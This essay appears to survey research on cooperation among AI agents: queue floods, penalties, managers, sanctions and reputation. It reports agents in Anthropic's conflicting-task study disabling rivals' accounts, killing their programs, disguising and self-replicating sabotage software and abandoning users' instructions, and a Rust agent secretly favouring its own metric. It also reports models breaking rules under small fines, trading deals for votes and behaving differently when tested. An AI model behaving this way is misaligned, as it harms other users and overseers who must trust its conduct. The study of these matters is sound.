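When the system had room for only one agent, the population that learned and formed groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Seven agents that each made a request with probability 1/7 would overload it in 26%.

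The coin-tossers had an initial advantage, however. With room for two agents, each made a request with probability 2/7, so average demand matched capacity exactly. The learning agents' starting dispositions were not matched to capacity, and in the main experiments they were spaced evenly from 0 to 1. If all their models gave the same forecast, average demand would start at 3.5 whatever the forecast was, because for every agent that followed it another would do the opposite. That exceeds a capacity of 2 but is well within a capacity of 5, which fits Johnson's finding that the ranking changed when capacity was about half the population.

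Learning did not correct this under scarcity. The agents adjusted their dispositions in small random steps, and the scoring rewarded them for correctly predicting the crowd's behavior rather than for keeping demand low. When the agents ran identical models, learning could also make matters worse. They all saw the same history and made the same forecast, so if their dispositions converged, as many as seven could make requests at once.

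Johnson concludes that model diversity also increases overload when capacity is scarce, but the evidence is mixed. Diverse models that did not learn did worse than the coin-tossers, though the coin-tossers had the right average demand built in. Among populations that learned, those with diverse models overloaded the system less than those with identical models.

### Groups, winners and losers

Outside code let agents form groups with others of similar disposition and leave a group that served them badly. Within about 50 rounds, the seven agents typically split into a group of three that trusted the forecasts, a group of three that did the opposite, and one agent on its own. Johnson acknowledges that agents might not form such groups without this code.

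A group of three that acts together fits within a capacity of 4 but overloads a capacity of 2. Even so, grouping reduced overload when capacity was scarce. In populations of 15, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population, and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%. Johnson attributes the benefit to smaller swings in demand. If each group acts as one, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of the squared group sizes, which is 19 for groups of 3, 3 and 1 but 49 for a single group of 7.

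Smaller swings in demand make overloads less severe, but not always rarer. If each group tossed a fair coin to decide whether to request capacity, a herd of seven agents would overload a capacity of 2 in 50% of rounds, while groups of 3, 3 and 1 would do so in 75%. The herd's overloads would be worse, with seven requests for two places. Lower variance alone therefore cannot explain why the system failed less often when agents formed groups.

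Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system was overloaded. When there was room for only one agent, agents that trusted the forecasts won in 84.2% of rounds, although the system was overloaded in 91.5%. A request for the resource could succeed only in the other 8.5% of rounds, so the agents that trusted the forecasts must have won at least 75.7% of rounds by holding back. They earned points for avoiding a crowd and rarely got the resource.

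This game also does not reward agents for causing an overload. If the other agents have already filled the capacity exactly, one more agent loses a point whether it holds back or makes the request that overloads the system. The overloads were therefore failures of coordination, not defection in the sense used here. A rota would prevent them, and no agent could gain by breaking it.

Johnson argues that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should run identical, cheap software in the cars, but that with five charging points it should use diverse models that learn. The cheap software works only if its designer knows how many cars will compete for how many charging points, and the number of cars changes by the hour.

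The "intelligence" in Johnson's title refers to diversity, learning and grouping, since the models were all small. For evidence on larger models, Johnson relies on *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), in which commercial models played a similar game and were told the capacity. With four agents and room for two, a group that included GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models did so in 53.8%, and random choice would do so in 31.25%.

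The case that larger models cause more overload is weak. Mori and Johnson suggest that stronger models reason alike and so act together, but they note that their runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities they assigned. Personality had a large effect. With three agents and room for one, agents told to be cautious overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, while agents told to be optimistic did so in 89%. Mori and Johnson also place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a cluster with moderately frequent requests and relatively high success, which is hard to reconcile with an overload rate of 72.5%.

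Persistence did not always help agents in these games. Three agents requested the resource in every round and never got it, because the system was overloaded every time. Agents that seldom made requests also did badly, and their longest stretches without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds. Users comparing results would have had little reason to copy either strategy.

### A race for places in a queue

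Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a system in which agents probably benefited from making requests more often. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up programs that asked the system 30 times per second to take their jobs. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

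This can happen even if no agent intends harm. Suppose ten agents each ask once per second, and each free place goes to whichever agent asks next, so each has a 10% chance of getting it. If one agent starts asking 30 times per second, it makes 30 of every 39 requests, so its chance rises to 77% and each other agent's falls to 2.6%. Once all ten do the same, each has a 10% chance again, but the system has to handle 300 requests per second instead of 10. If handling requests uses bandwidth that the jobs need, every agent ends up worse off than at the start.

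This is a social dilemma, unlike the game with unknown capacity. Every agent in the model does better by asking faster, whatever the others do, so doing so counts as defection even if the agent only wants to finish its job. An agreement to ask once per second would help all ten agents, but each could gain by breaking it.

Anthropic attributes the flood mainly to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model in the same situation tend to choose the same tactic. In the simple model, however, even very different agents would have reason to speed up, so more varied agents might only delay the race. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but says its success would depend on their instructions and the model's inclination to collaborate. A cap on each agent's requests would not require their cooperation. The figures come from a single run, and they do not show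 how much work was lost because Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In the same study, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions. Each agent had to convert the same Python program, running on a shared machine, into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

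The conflict began over which version would run on the machine, but it escalated until agents were excluding one another. With every model, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised their own software as someone else's. Some of the sabotage software could copy itself.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four kinds of ending: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one agent refused to continue; truce, where every agent agreed to stop competing; and unresolved, where the conflict was still going when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended by force or were among the dozens left unresolved.

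Agents could do damage before reaching a truce, and the share of truces does not measure that damage. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict productively. In some of these episodes, an agent won by force, reversed what it had done and then made peace. More skilled agents therefore excluded their rivals faster, even when they later reversed the exclusion.

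Many truces began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. The agents then apologised in shared files, removed their sabotage software and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Even then, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version, while reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

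It is unclear how far Mythos 5 would make peace in other settings. A LessWrong post about the study, also titled *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, asks whether the behaviour emerged on its own or because Anthropic trained the model to cooperate. If it came from training on similar conflicts, it might not carry over to very different ones.

### Selfishness or loyalty

An agent that locks out the others is a defector when judged by its effects, but none of these agents needed any goal beyond its assigned task. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson links such conflict to overeagerness and warns that as training pushes agents harder to achieve their goals, even subtle mistakes may cause surprising conflict.

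Another Anthropic experiment gives some support to the view that incompatible instructions were the main cause. Groups of up to 80 agents with a common goal spent 12 hours building a game in a shared codebase. Anthropic reports abandoned work as the problem and does not mention sabotage. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few of these made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments differed in many ways besides whether the agents' goals were compatible.

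If agents sabotage each other out of loyalty to conflicting instructions, the remedy starts with the people who assign the work. They can check for incompatible tasks before granting access, tell agents who else is authorised to use a machine, and name someone to decide when instructions clash. A penalty for sabotage would leave each agent under the same pressure to finish its task. Anderson makes the related point that, in training, adding a second model to penalise bad behaviour can teach agents to hide the behaviour if it still earns high rewards.

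Whether an agent is selected depends less on its motive than on whether it succeeds in excluding its rivals. A user who sees only that the conversion is finished may keep the agent that locked the others out, no matter how loyal it was. The remedy is to make exclusion fail, for example by denying agents control over one another's accounts or by restoring access after every lockout. Restricting accounts would not end the conflict by itself, since agents could still replace one another's versions of the program.

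Suppose two agents compete for the same capacity, and each either seeks a truce or tries to lock the other out by force. If only one uses force, it earns 3 points and the other earns nothing. Two truce-seekers settle the matter by a fair contest and average 1.5 points each, while two forceful agents each lose 1 point in an endless fight. These payoffs make a snowdrift game, and in a large population with random partners, the replicator equation leads to 40% truce-seekers and 60% forceful agents. If each side loses 6 points in an endless fight instead of 1, the share of truce-seekers rises to 80%. If an operator undoes enough of each lockout to reduce its value from 3 points to 1, seeking a truce is always better and force dies out.

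Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether real truce-seekers could compete successfully in this way. All three agents in an episode ran the same model, so Mythos 5 agents made peace only with each other. A truce needed every agent's consent, so a single Opus 4.6 agent among them might have prevented one, or locked the others out while they were negotiating.

Training agents to yield more readily would reduce such fights, but Anderson warns that agents that easily give up their own task for a group's are more likely to join large-scale collusion. Anderson also warns that agents trained to resist exploitation may hold their goals so firmly that people find them harder to correct.

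## Monitoring and penalties imposed by an operator

An operator that runs a shared service can monitor agents and penalise those that defect. An agent that weighs costs against benefits has reason not to defect if

pS > g

where g is its gain from defecting, p is the probability that the operator detects the defection and S is the penalty. In the four-player public goods game, g is 0.5 per round. If the operator detects a tenth of defections, the penalty has to exceed 5, or two and a half times what each player earns in a round of full cooperation.

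### Errors, costs and group size

Monitoring also produces false alarms. If the operator wrongly penalises a cooperator with probability f, cooperating no longer keeps an agent safe, and the condition becomes

(p − f)S > g

With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed these values:

| | 4 players | 64 players |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Penalty needed, no false alarms | 5 | 9.7 |
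| Penalty needed, 2% false alarms | 6.25 | 12.1 |
| Penalty needed, 5% false alarms | 10 | 19.4 |
| Cooperator's average loss per round at 5% | 0.5 | 0.97 |

Full cooperation is worth 1 unit per round to each player. In the group of 64, fines from a 5% false-alarm rate would take nearly all of that from cooperators, unless the operator returned the fines to the group. If false alarms were as likely as correct detections, no penalty would deter anyone.

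The table applies to an operator that detects the same share of defections in both groups. An operator that can check only one agent per round would catch a given defector 25% of the time in a group of four, but 1.6% of the time in a group of 64. Even without false alarms, the penalty needed would rise from 2 to 62.

Rare checks with heavy fines seem to use fewer resources than constant monitoring. Suppose a check uses 0.4 units of the operator's resources and never fails. Checking every agent in every round uses 0.4 units per agent and requires a penalty of just over 0.5. If the operator checks a tenth of the agents each round, it uses 0.04 units per agent, and a penalty of just over 5 has the same average effect.

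However, users who copy successful agents may not see that average. Suppose the operator catches 10% of defectors and fines them 6 units each, so that defectors earn 0.1 less than cooperators on average. A defector that escapes detection finishes the round 0.5 units ahead of a cooperator. If users compare a single round under the Fermi rule with β = 10, a cooperator's user copies a randomly chosen defector 89% of the time. If the operator instead caught every defector and fined each 0.6 units, average earnings would be the same, but the user would copy the defector only 27% of the time. Small, certain fines therefore discourage users from copying defectors more than large, rare fines do, unless users compare results over many rounds.

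An operator can protect honest agents by tolerating some complaints before it penalizes anyone, but some dishonesty then goes unpunished. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) calculates how much harm a merchant agent could do to customers without losing any reputation. On the paper's scale, the harm is 0.023 in the base case. It rises to 0.088 if the detection rate falls to 30%, and to 0.125 if the rate of false complaints quadruples to 20%, because the operator then has to set a higher threshold for penalties.

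### How language models respond to fines

The deterrence condition comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested it in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* on twelve models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental rule covered purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. With a $2,400 fine, breaking the rule is profitable unless detection is certain, and with a $7,200 fine, it is profitable only if the chance of detection is below one-third.

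When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, though five models still complied every time. A likely audit and a $7,200 fine brought Gemini back to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop in compliance to the result of a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they saw the fine as a price.

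A sufficient fine did not guarantee compliance either. When the prompt described the rule as optional, Gemini complied only 18% of the time despite the large fine and likely audit. News that another company had paid a fine made some models more compliant. Under a neutrally worded rule with the small fine, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. Under the same rule and fine, every model complied at most 9% of the time when a user mentioned an urgent deadline. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials. The assistants acted alone, so the experiment tests responses to fines but not competition between agents.

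Models may also overlook incentives that nobody spells out. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and misleading reports under different audit policies. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, they nearly always chose the most profitable one, which was truthful under one policy and misleading under another. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the policy, they chose truthful reports much less often. An operator that relies on deterrence therefore has reason to publish the penalty and the chance of detection, provided that the expected penalty exceeds the gain from misconduct.

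### Agents with little to lose

An operator cannot collect more in fines than an agent has. If an agent holds 2 units and the operator detects 10% of defections, the agent's expected loss from defecting is at most 0.2 units, however large the official fine. To make that loss exceed a gain of 0.5 units, the operator would have to detect more than a quarter of defections or require a deposit of more than 5 units before letting the agent in.

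Restarting an agent can make suspension ineffective too. In the public goods game, an agent outside the group keeps its own unit and earns 1 per round, instead of the 2 it would earn in a fully cooperative group. With 10% detection, a suspension has to last more than five rounds to deter defection. If the user can start a fresh copy under a new account after one round, the suspension reduces earnings by 1 unit, or an average of 0.1 per defection.

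The effect of a penalty also depends on who bears it. A running copy of an agent may have no savings or reputation to lose, and if the operator shuts it down, its user keeps what it gained. Banning the underlying model gives the developer a reason to fix the problem, but also penalises users whose agents behaved well. The user, or the company that deployed the agent, usually has lasting assets and can change the agent or its instructions. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) point out in *Guardrails Between Agents* that courts, contracts and liability still apply to organisations that run agents. Fining the user can work even if the agent never learns of the fine, because a user who is fined repeatedly may switch to a more restrained agent.

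Somebody also needs the authority to collect the fine. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of governance. A single organisation that runs every agent can impose penalties on its own. Organisations that share an environment have to agree on common rules. On the open internet, no central body governs every agent.

### An agent that ignored its penalties

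Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested penalties in a simulated town of ten agents, all running the same Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also intimidate, punch or steal from one another and burn down buildings. Victims and witnesses could report an offence, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction.

The researchers estimated that intimidating another agent gained the offender 80 points of influence, while a proven report took away 210. But agents reported only about a third of offences. Even when a complete record of actions could prove every genuine report, the expected penalty was about 69 points, so offenders still gained influence on average. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of offences to make intimidation a net loss. Reporting was also risky, because offenders went on to target the agents that had reported them.

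One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the offences and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next offence was one hour of game time. Anchor had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as further conflict. When proof came from the complete record instead of witnesses, offences by the other nine agents fell from 28 to 11 over five runs, while Anchor's fell only from 126 to 107.

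The record may not have caused all of this fall, because the prompt also told the agents that proof was certain. The three researchers helped design the system that kept the record, and the experiment used only one model. The experiment is mainly evidence about a single agent whose instructions favoured conflict. A penalty that leaves such instructions in place may have little effect, so removal is the more promising response.

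### Removal and new arrivals

Deterrence works only if agents or their users respond to the prospect of a penalty. Removal works on any defector the operator catches, but does not stop new ones from arriving. Suppose each selfish agent leaves an average of 0.8 successors per period, counting the agent itself if it remains, and 10 new selfish agents arrive. If there are N selfish agents now, the number in the next period is

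0.8N + 10

The number of selfish agents stops changing at 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. A service that starts with 200 has 170 in the next period and 146 in the one after, while a service that starts with none has 10 and then 18. Both approach 50.

Stricter removal lowers this level. If each selfish agent leaves 0.4 successors, the number settles at about 17. But in the original example, if half of the agents lost each period return under new accounts, each selfish agent in effect leaves 0.9 successors and the number settles at 100. If each left more than one, the number would keep growing even without new arrivals. Deterrence can help by reducing arrivals, since halving arrivals halves the final number.

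If arrivals of selfish agents grow by 5% per period, the total number of selfish agents eventually grows at the same rate and stays at about 4.2 times the latest period's arrivals. Their share of the population rises only if the number of other agents grows more slowly.

Agents that can remove others may also remove cooperators, because when there is too little for everyone, exiling even a restrained agent leaves more for the rest. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a resource could write rules that fined excessive harvests or exiled a member. In the harshest setting, harvests could not support all five. How readily agents sacrificed others or themselves depended on scarcity and on one sentence in the prompt.

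### Enforcement paid for in advance

Members of a group can pay for enforcement themselves. In pool punishment, they pay into a fund before they know whether anyone will defect, whereas in peer punishment individuals pay to penalise defectors afterwards. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) modelled both in groups of five.

In their main example, a contribution of 1 becomes 3, which the other four members share equally. Paying into the fund costs 0.7, and each member who pays adds 0.7 to the fine on every offender. If the other four members all contribute and pay, the fifth can expect:

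| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Contribute and pay into the fund | 1.3 |
| Contribute but not pay, if the fund ignores this | 2 |
| Contribute but not pay, if the fund fines this | −0.8 |
| Neither contribute nor pay | 0.2 |
| Stay out of the group | 1 |

If the fund ignores non-payment, members do best by leaving the cost to others. When agents strongly favour successful strategies and rarely try new ones at random, only one-seventh of the population pays into the fund in the long run. The rest is divided equally among contributors who do not pay, defectors and those who stay out. If the fund also fines non-payers, members who contribute and pay take over.

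The result is stable, but members give up 0.7 in every round even when there is nobody to punish, so they earn 1.3 instead of the 2 they would earn if everyone contributed without a fund. They still do better than they would by staying out, or in a group where everyone defects and earns 0.

Participation also has to be optional. If everyone must take part, defectors take over, because a lone member who contributes and pays among four defectors loses 1.7 while each defector still gains 0.05. Agents that are free to leave a failing group can earn 1 alone. If two of them then start a new group with a fund, they earn 1.3 each, so cooperation can begin again. A coding agent with only one codebase to work in does not have this option. However, a platform that charges an entry fee for monitoring can refuse non-payers access instead of fining them.

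It is less clear whether fines for non-payment are necessary when individuals interact only with their neighbours. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) found them necessary, but *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) reports that spatial patterns can sustain pool punishment without them.

### Agents under a manager

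Language-model agents do not always choose to live under sanctions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. The older model o1-mini chose sanctions 28% of the time and contributed an average of 5.4 of its 20 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B chose them almost every time and contributed 18.7. Choosing sanctions did not guarantee cooperation, since o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting always chose them but contributed only 11.1.

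In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Seyedin, Yun and colleagues put a manager in charge of punishment. Five agents each received 20 tokens per round in a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. An agent that kept all 20 ended the round with 13.6 more tokens than if it had contributed them. The manager could see every contribution and had 10 tokens for punishment. Each token it spent took 3 from a worker.

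A fine of 15 tokens, half the punishment budget, outweighed the gain from contributing nothing, so the manager could deter one or two defectors. If all four workers contributed nothing, an equal split would fine each only 7.5 tokens, which is too little to deter them. The manager had a separate budget for rewards, but everything it spent on rewards or punishment reduced its own payoff.

The most striking result came from Grok 3, which contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. This increase can't be attributed to the manager alone, because the managed agents could also send messages, and in a separate test, messages without a manager raised Grok's rate to 95%. Qwen Plus contributed in 62% of cases with messages alone and in 56% to 76% with a manager. These rates count any contribution above zero as cooperation.

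Groups that mixed five models provide a better comparison because they could exchange messages both with and without a manager. Agents contributed in 99% to 100% of cases under an elected manager, and in 80.5% to 99.5% without one. Contributions differed clearly in every mix except the one without Qwen, which suggests that a manager matters most when a group includes a persistent defector. Seyedin and colleagues ran each unmanaged mix only twice, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

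In six other pairings, a manager running one model supervised four workers running another. The workers contributed in at least 91% of cases even though the managers never punished or rewarded anyone. The threat of punishment may have been enough, but these groups could also talk, which may have contributed to the result.

Claude and Qwen offered private deals in exchange for votes even when the manager role had no salary, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began doing so when it came with 5 tokens per round. Elections did little to correct this, as groups running a single model kept their manager in all 27 elections and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48.

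### Published rules with automatic sanctions

An operator can leave less to a manager's discretion by publishing the rules and applying sanctions automatically. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a market where two agents acted as companies and decided how much of two products to make. The companies could collude by each specialising in one product, which benefited them at their customers' expense.

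A program monitored production and market shares and applied a published series of sanctions. After a warning, a company faced fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Persistent collusion could lead to temporary suspension, and improved behaviour could earn credits that reduced later penalties. A companion paper by Pierucci and colleagues (2026), also titled *Institutional AI*, describes such rules as a graph of the possible statuses, such as fined or suspended, and the permitted moves between them.

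The fines increase because a larger fine can deter collusion at a lower chance of detection. Suppose collusion raises a company's profit from 100 to 120. A fine of 35% of profit is 42, so the expected fine exceeds the gain of 20 only if the chance of detection is above about 48%. With a 100% fine, which is 120, a chance above about 17% is enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared these rules with a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, using 90 runs for each condition.

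| | No rules | Written ban | Automatic sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The improvement required frequent enforcement. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it intervened in 81 of the 90 runs. The researchers had set it to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some early collusion.

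The fall in collusion may overstate the benefit to customers, because the researchers measured collusion partly by specialisation and market concentration, which also triggered sanctions. Agents could have avoided these signs while restricting production in other ways. Profits fell by 16%, but some of that fall reflects the fines. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in an experiment is weaker evidence of how they will behave in deployment.

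Automatic sanctions also depend on an honest operator. In a further experiment by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, three organisations had agents in the simulated town, and one of them operated the only system for blocking offences and judging reports. While this operator was honest, it blocked every attempted offence. When the researchers programmed it to favour its own side, it let its own agents commit 71 offences, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 false reports it had filed against innocent agents from the other organisations. The agents continued to send it complaints, and none proposed removing any of its agents from the town.

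## Reputation among agents

Agents can also discourage defection without an operator by refusing to help those known to have defected. In the two-player games described earlier, only the injured partner could retaliate. When agents have reputations, one that cheats a partner can lose the help of strangers too. Biologists call cooperation sustained this way indirect reciprocity. This mechanism could not have protected cooperators in Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, because the assistants were anonymous.

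### When helping a stranger pays

The standard model is the donor game. Agents meet in random pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. The same two agents do not meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour.

Suppose that every agent helps any recipient it does not know to be a defector, and that a donor knows the recipient's record with probability q. Over one turn in each role, a cooperator pays c, receives b and earns b − c. A defector pays nothing and receives help only from donors that do not know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b. Cooperating therefore pays more if

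qb > c

Cooperators earn more than defectors only if the probability that donors know a recipient's record is greater than the cost of donating divided by the benefit to the recipient. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) takes this condition from 1998 work by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. If the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1, a cooperator earns 1. A defector earns 1.4 if donors know its record 30% of the time, 1 at 50% and 0.4 at 80%, so donors must know records more than half the time. If the benefit were ten times the cost, they would need to know records only more than a tenth of the time.

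False records raise the share of defectors that donors have to recognise. If mistakes lead donors to refuse 10% of cooperators, a cooperator earns 0.9 instead of 1, and that share must exceed 55%.

### Judging a refusal

Agents also need a rule for updating records. Under the simplest one, image scoring, a donor's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, whoever the recipient is. A donor that refuses to help a defector therefore saves c but damages its own record, and may later lose a benefit of b as a result. If one refusal is enough to lose that benefit, the donor does better to help the defector whenever qb > c. The condition that favors cooperation thus also leaves a donor worse off if it punishes a defector. Vallinder and Hughes explain that agents that help everyone can then become common, and that defectors can exploit them.

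The remedy is to judge why a donor refused. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules, the "leading eight", that can keep cooperation stable when every record is either good or bad. Under all eight, a donor with a good record refuses a recipient with a bad one and keeps its good record. A coding agent that declined to review changes from a notoriously careless colleague would lose standing under image scoring but not under these rules.

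Such rules require agents to know whom a donor refused and to agree on that recipient's record. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work by Hilbe and colleagues showing that the leading eight can become unstable when agents rely on private, noisy observations. Suppose one agent wrongly believes that another has defected and refuses to help it. Observers who know the recipient as a cooperator will see an unjustified refusal and may refuse to help the donor, so one error can cause several disputes. A public record would prevent the disagreement, but everyone would share its errors, and manipulators would need to corrupt only one record.

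### The price of a new name

A bad record deters an agent only if neither the agent nor its operator can easily discard it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem for people on the internet. Its players meet random partners in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A lone defector earns 2 while its partner loses 1. A fraction α of players leaves each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but players can change names for free. If players trusted newcomers, someone could defect in every round and return each time under a new name.

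Even when players can change names, cooperation can survive if newcomers cooperate with established players who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of players leave each round, established players need to defect in about 58% of their encounters with newcomers. At that rate, a player who defects and then changes names gains 1 unit from defecting but loses 1 unit, on average, by starting again as a newcomer.

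Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than an average payoff of

1 − α/(2 − α)

per round. With permanent names, the average would be close to 1. If 1% of players leave each round, free name changes reduce it to 0.995. If 10% leave, it falls to 0.947, and if 25% leave, to 0.857. Cheap names therefore do little damage among long-lived agents but more among agents that last only a few rounds, because a larger share of the population is always paying dues.

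An entry fee could replace these dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich players might exclude poor ones. Friedman and Resnick preferred an intermediary that would issue each person only one name per community, with encryption to keep their identity private. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that methods of proving personhood, such as biometric checks, do not work for agents, because operators can duplicate them at almost no cost. An intermediary could instead issue names to operators, whose agents would share a record.

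Friedman and Resnick's players use one name at a time, but an operator can run many agents at once. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Reid and colleagues describe an agent using three identities to report good dealings with a fourth. They also cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, in which researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. That is about 88 agents per person, though someone may have honest reasons to run many.

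*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation system can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all identities alike, because an attacker can always create fake identities whose reports look like those of an honest community. Some systems that treat identities differently can resist these attacks, for instance by giving more weight to reports from sources that an agent already trusts. This protects established agents better than newcomers, which have no trusted sources yet.

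### Whose record it is

It is also unclear what a reputation record should describe. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the trained model, which stays the same until it is retrained, from the configured agent, which combines the model with a prompt and tools and may last for only one task. Thousands of running copies may share a configuration, and each disappears when its process ends.

A reputation record for each running copy of a model would usually be too short to matter. A record for the whole model would last longer but create another social dilemma. If 1,000 operators shared one model's record equally, an operator whose agent defected would keep the gain and bear only a thousandth of the damage to the record. A record for each operator avoids both problems, since it persists across restarts and the operator bears the full loss.

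An operator's record may not predict how its newest agent will behave. After a model update, the operator still has a reputation to protect, but the agent's past conduct becomes a weaker guide to its future behavior. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for reputation in open-source software, therefore recommends identifying the model family, the deployed version, the surrounding software and the operator separately. Otherwise, a trustworthy operator could be blamed for another company's faulty software. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns of fraud in which an agent runs an altered or malicious model behind its registered identity.

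When an agent is copied, two processes can have the same memory, and *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether both are the original agent. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give each copy a new identity that names its parent. In *SAGA* (2025), a security design in which only users can register agents, an agent's copy of itself keeps the parent's identity.

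Whether copies of an agent share a reputation affects deterrence. If copies inherited a good record but did not share later damage to it, an operator could copy a trusted agent a hundred times and cheat once with each copy. If they shared a reputation, the first exposed fraud would damage it for every copy, but so would an attack that hijacked a single copy.

### Reviews without evidence

A reputation system also needs honest reports. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a public registry that began operating in January 2026 under the ERC-8004 standard. The registry records agents' identities and reviews on blockchains, which are shared ledgers without a central operator. By 13 May, it listed more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains, but only 3% to 15% of the agents on each blockchain had a valid registration file that listed a service.

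The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can avoid this rule by opening another account. Reviewers do not have to show that they dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or task. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
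|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same initial source of money. Shared funding does not prove that one party controls the accounts, since unrelated people can receive money from one source, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents.

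Manipulating ratings was cheap compared with what agents earned. On scales that run to 100, a single top rating would lift the median agent's average to 90. On Base, that rating would cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments. The registry also accepts numbers far outside any normal scale. One review of about −155,000 would reduce the average of the most-reviewed agent, which had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, to zero. Using the median instead of the average would prevent a single review from doing this, because an attacker would have to control about half the reviews. That is still possible where reviews cost so little.

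The standard's designers expected users to count only reviews from reviewers they trusted. This depends on a system for rating reviewers, which Xiong and colleagues found did not yet exist.

### Enough future business

Even an accurate, permanent record deters fraud only if keeping it clean brings in enough future business. Suppose a good record adds 1 unit to the profit on each later job, and each job has a 90% chance of leading to another. The record is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 units, so a fraud that gains more than 9 units is profitable even if everyone learns of it. If the agent's operator could build an equally good record under a new name after five jobs, the fraud would cost the operator only about 3.7 units. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes this trade-off between preserving a reputation and exploiting it for a one-time gain, and notes that whoever controls a discarded identity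 may face no serious consequences.

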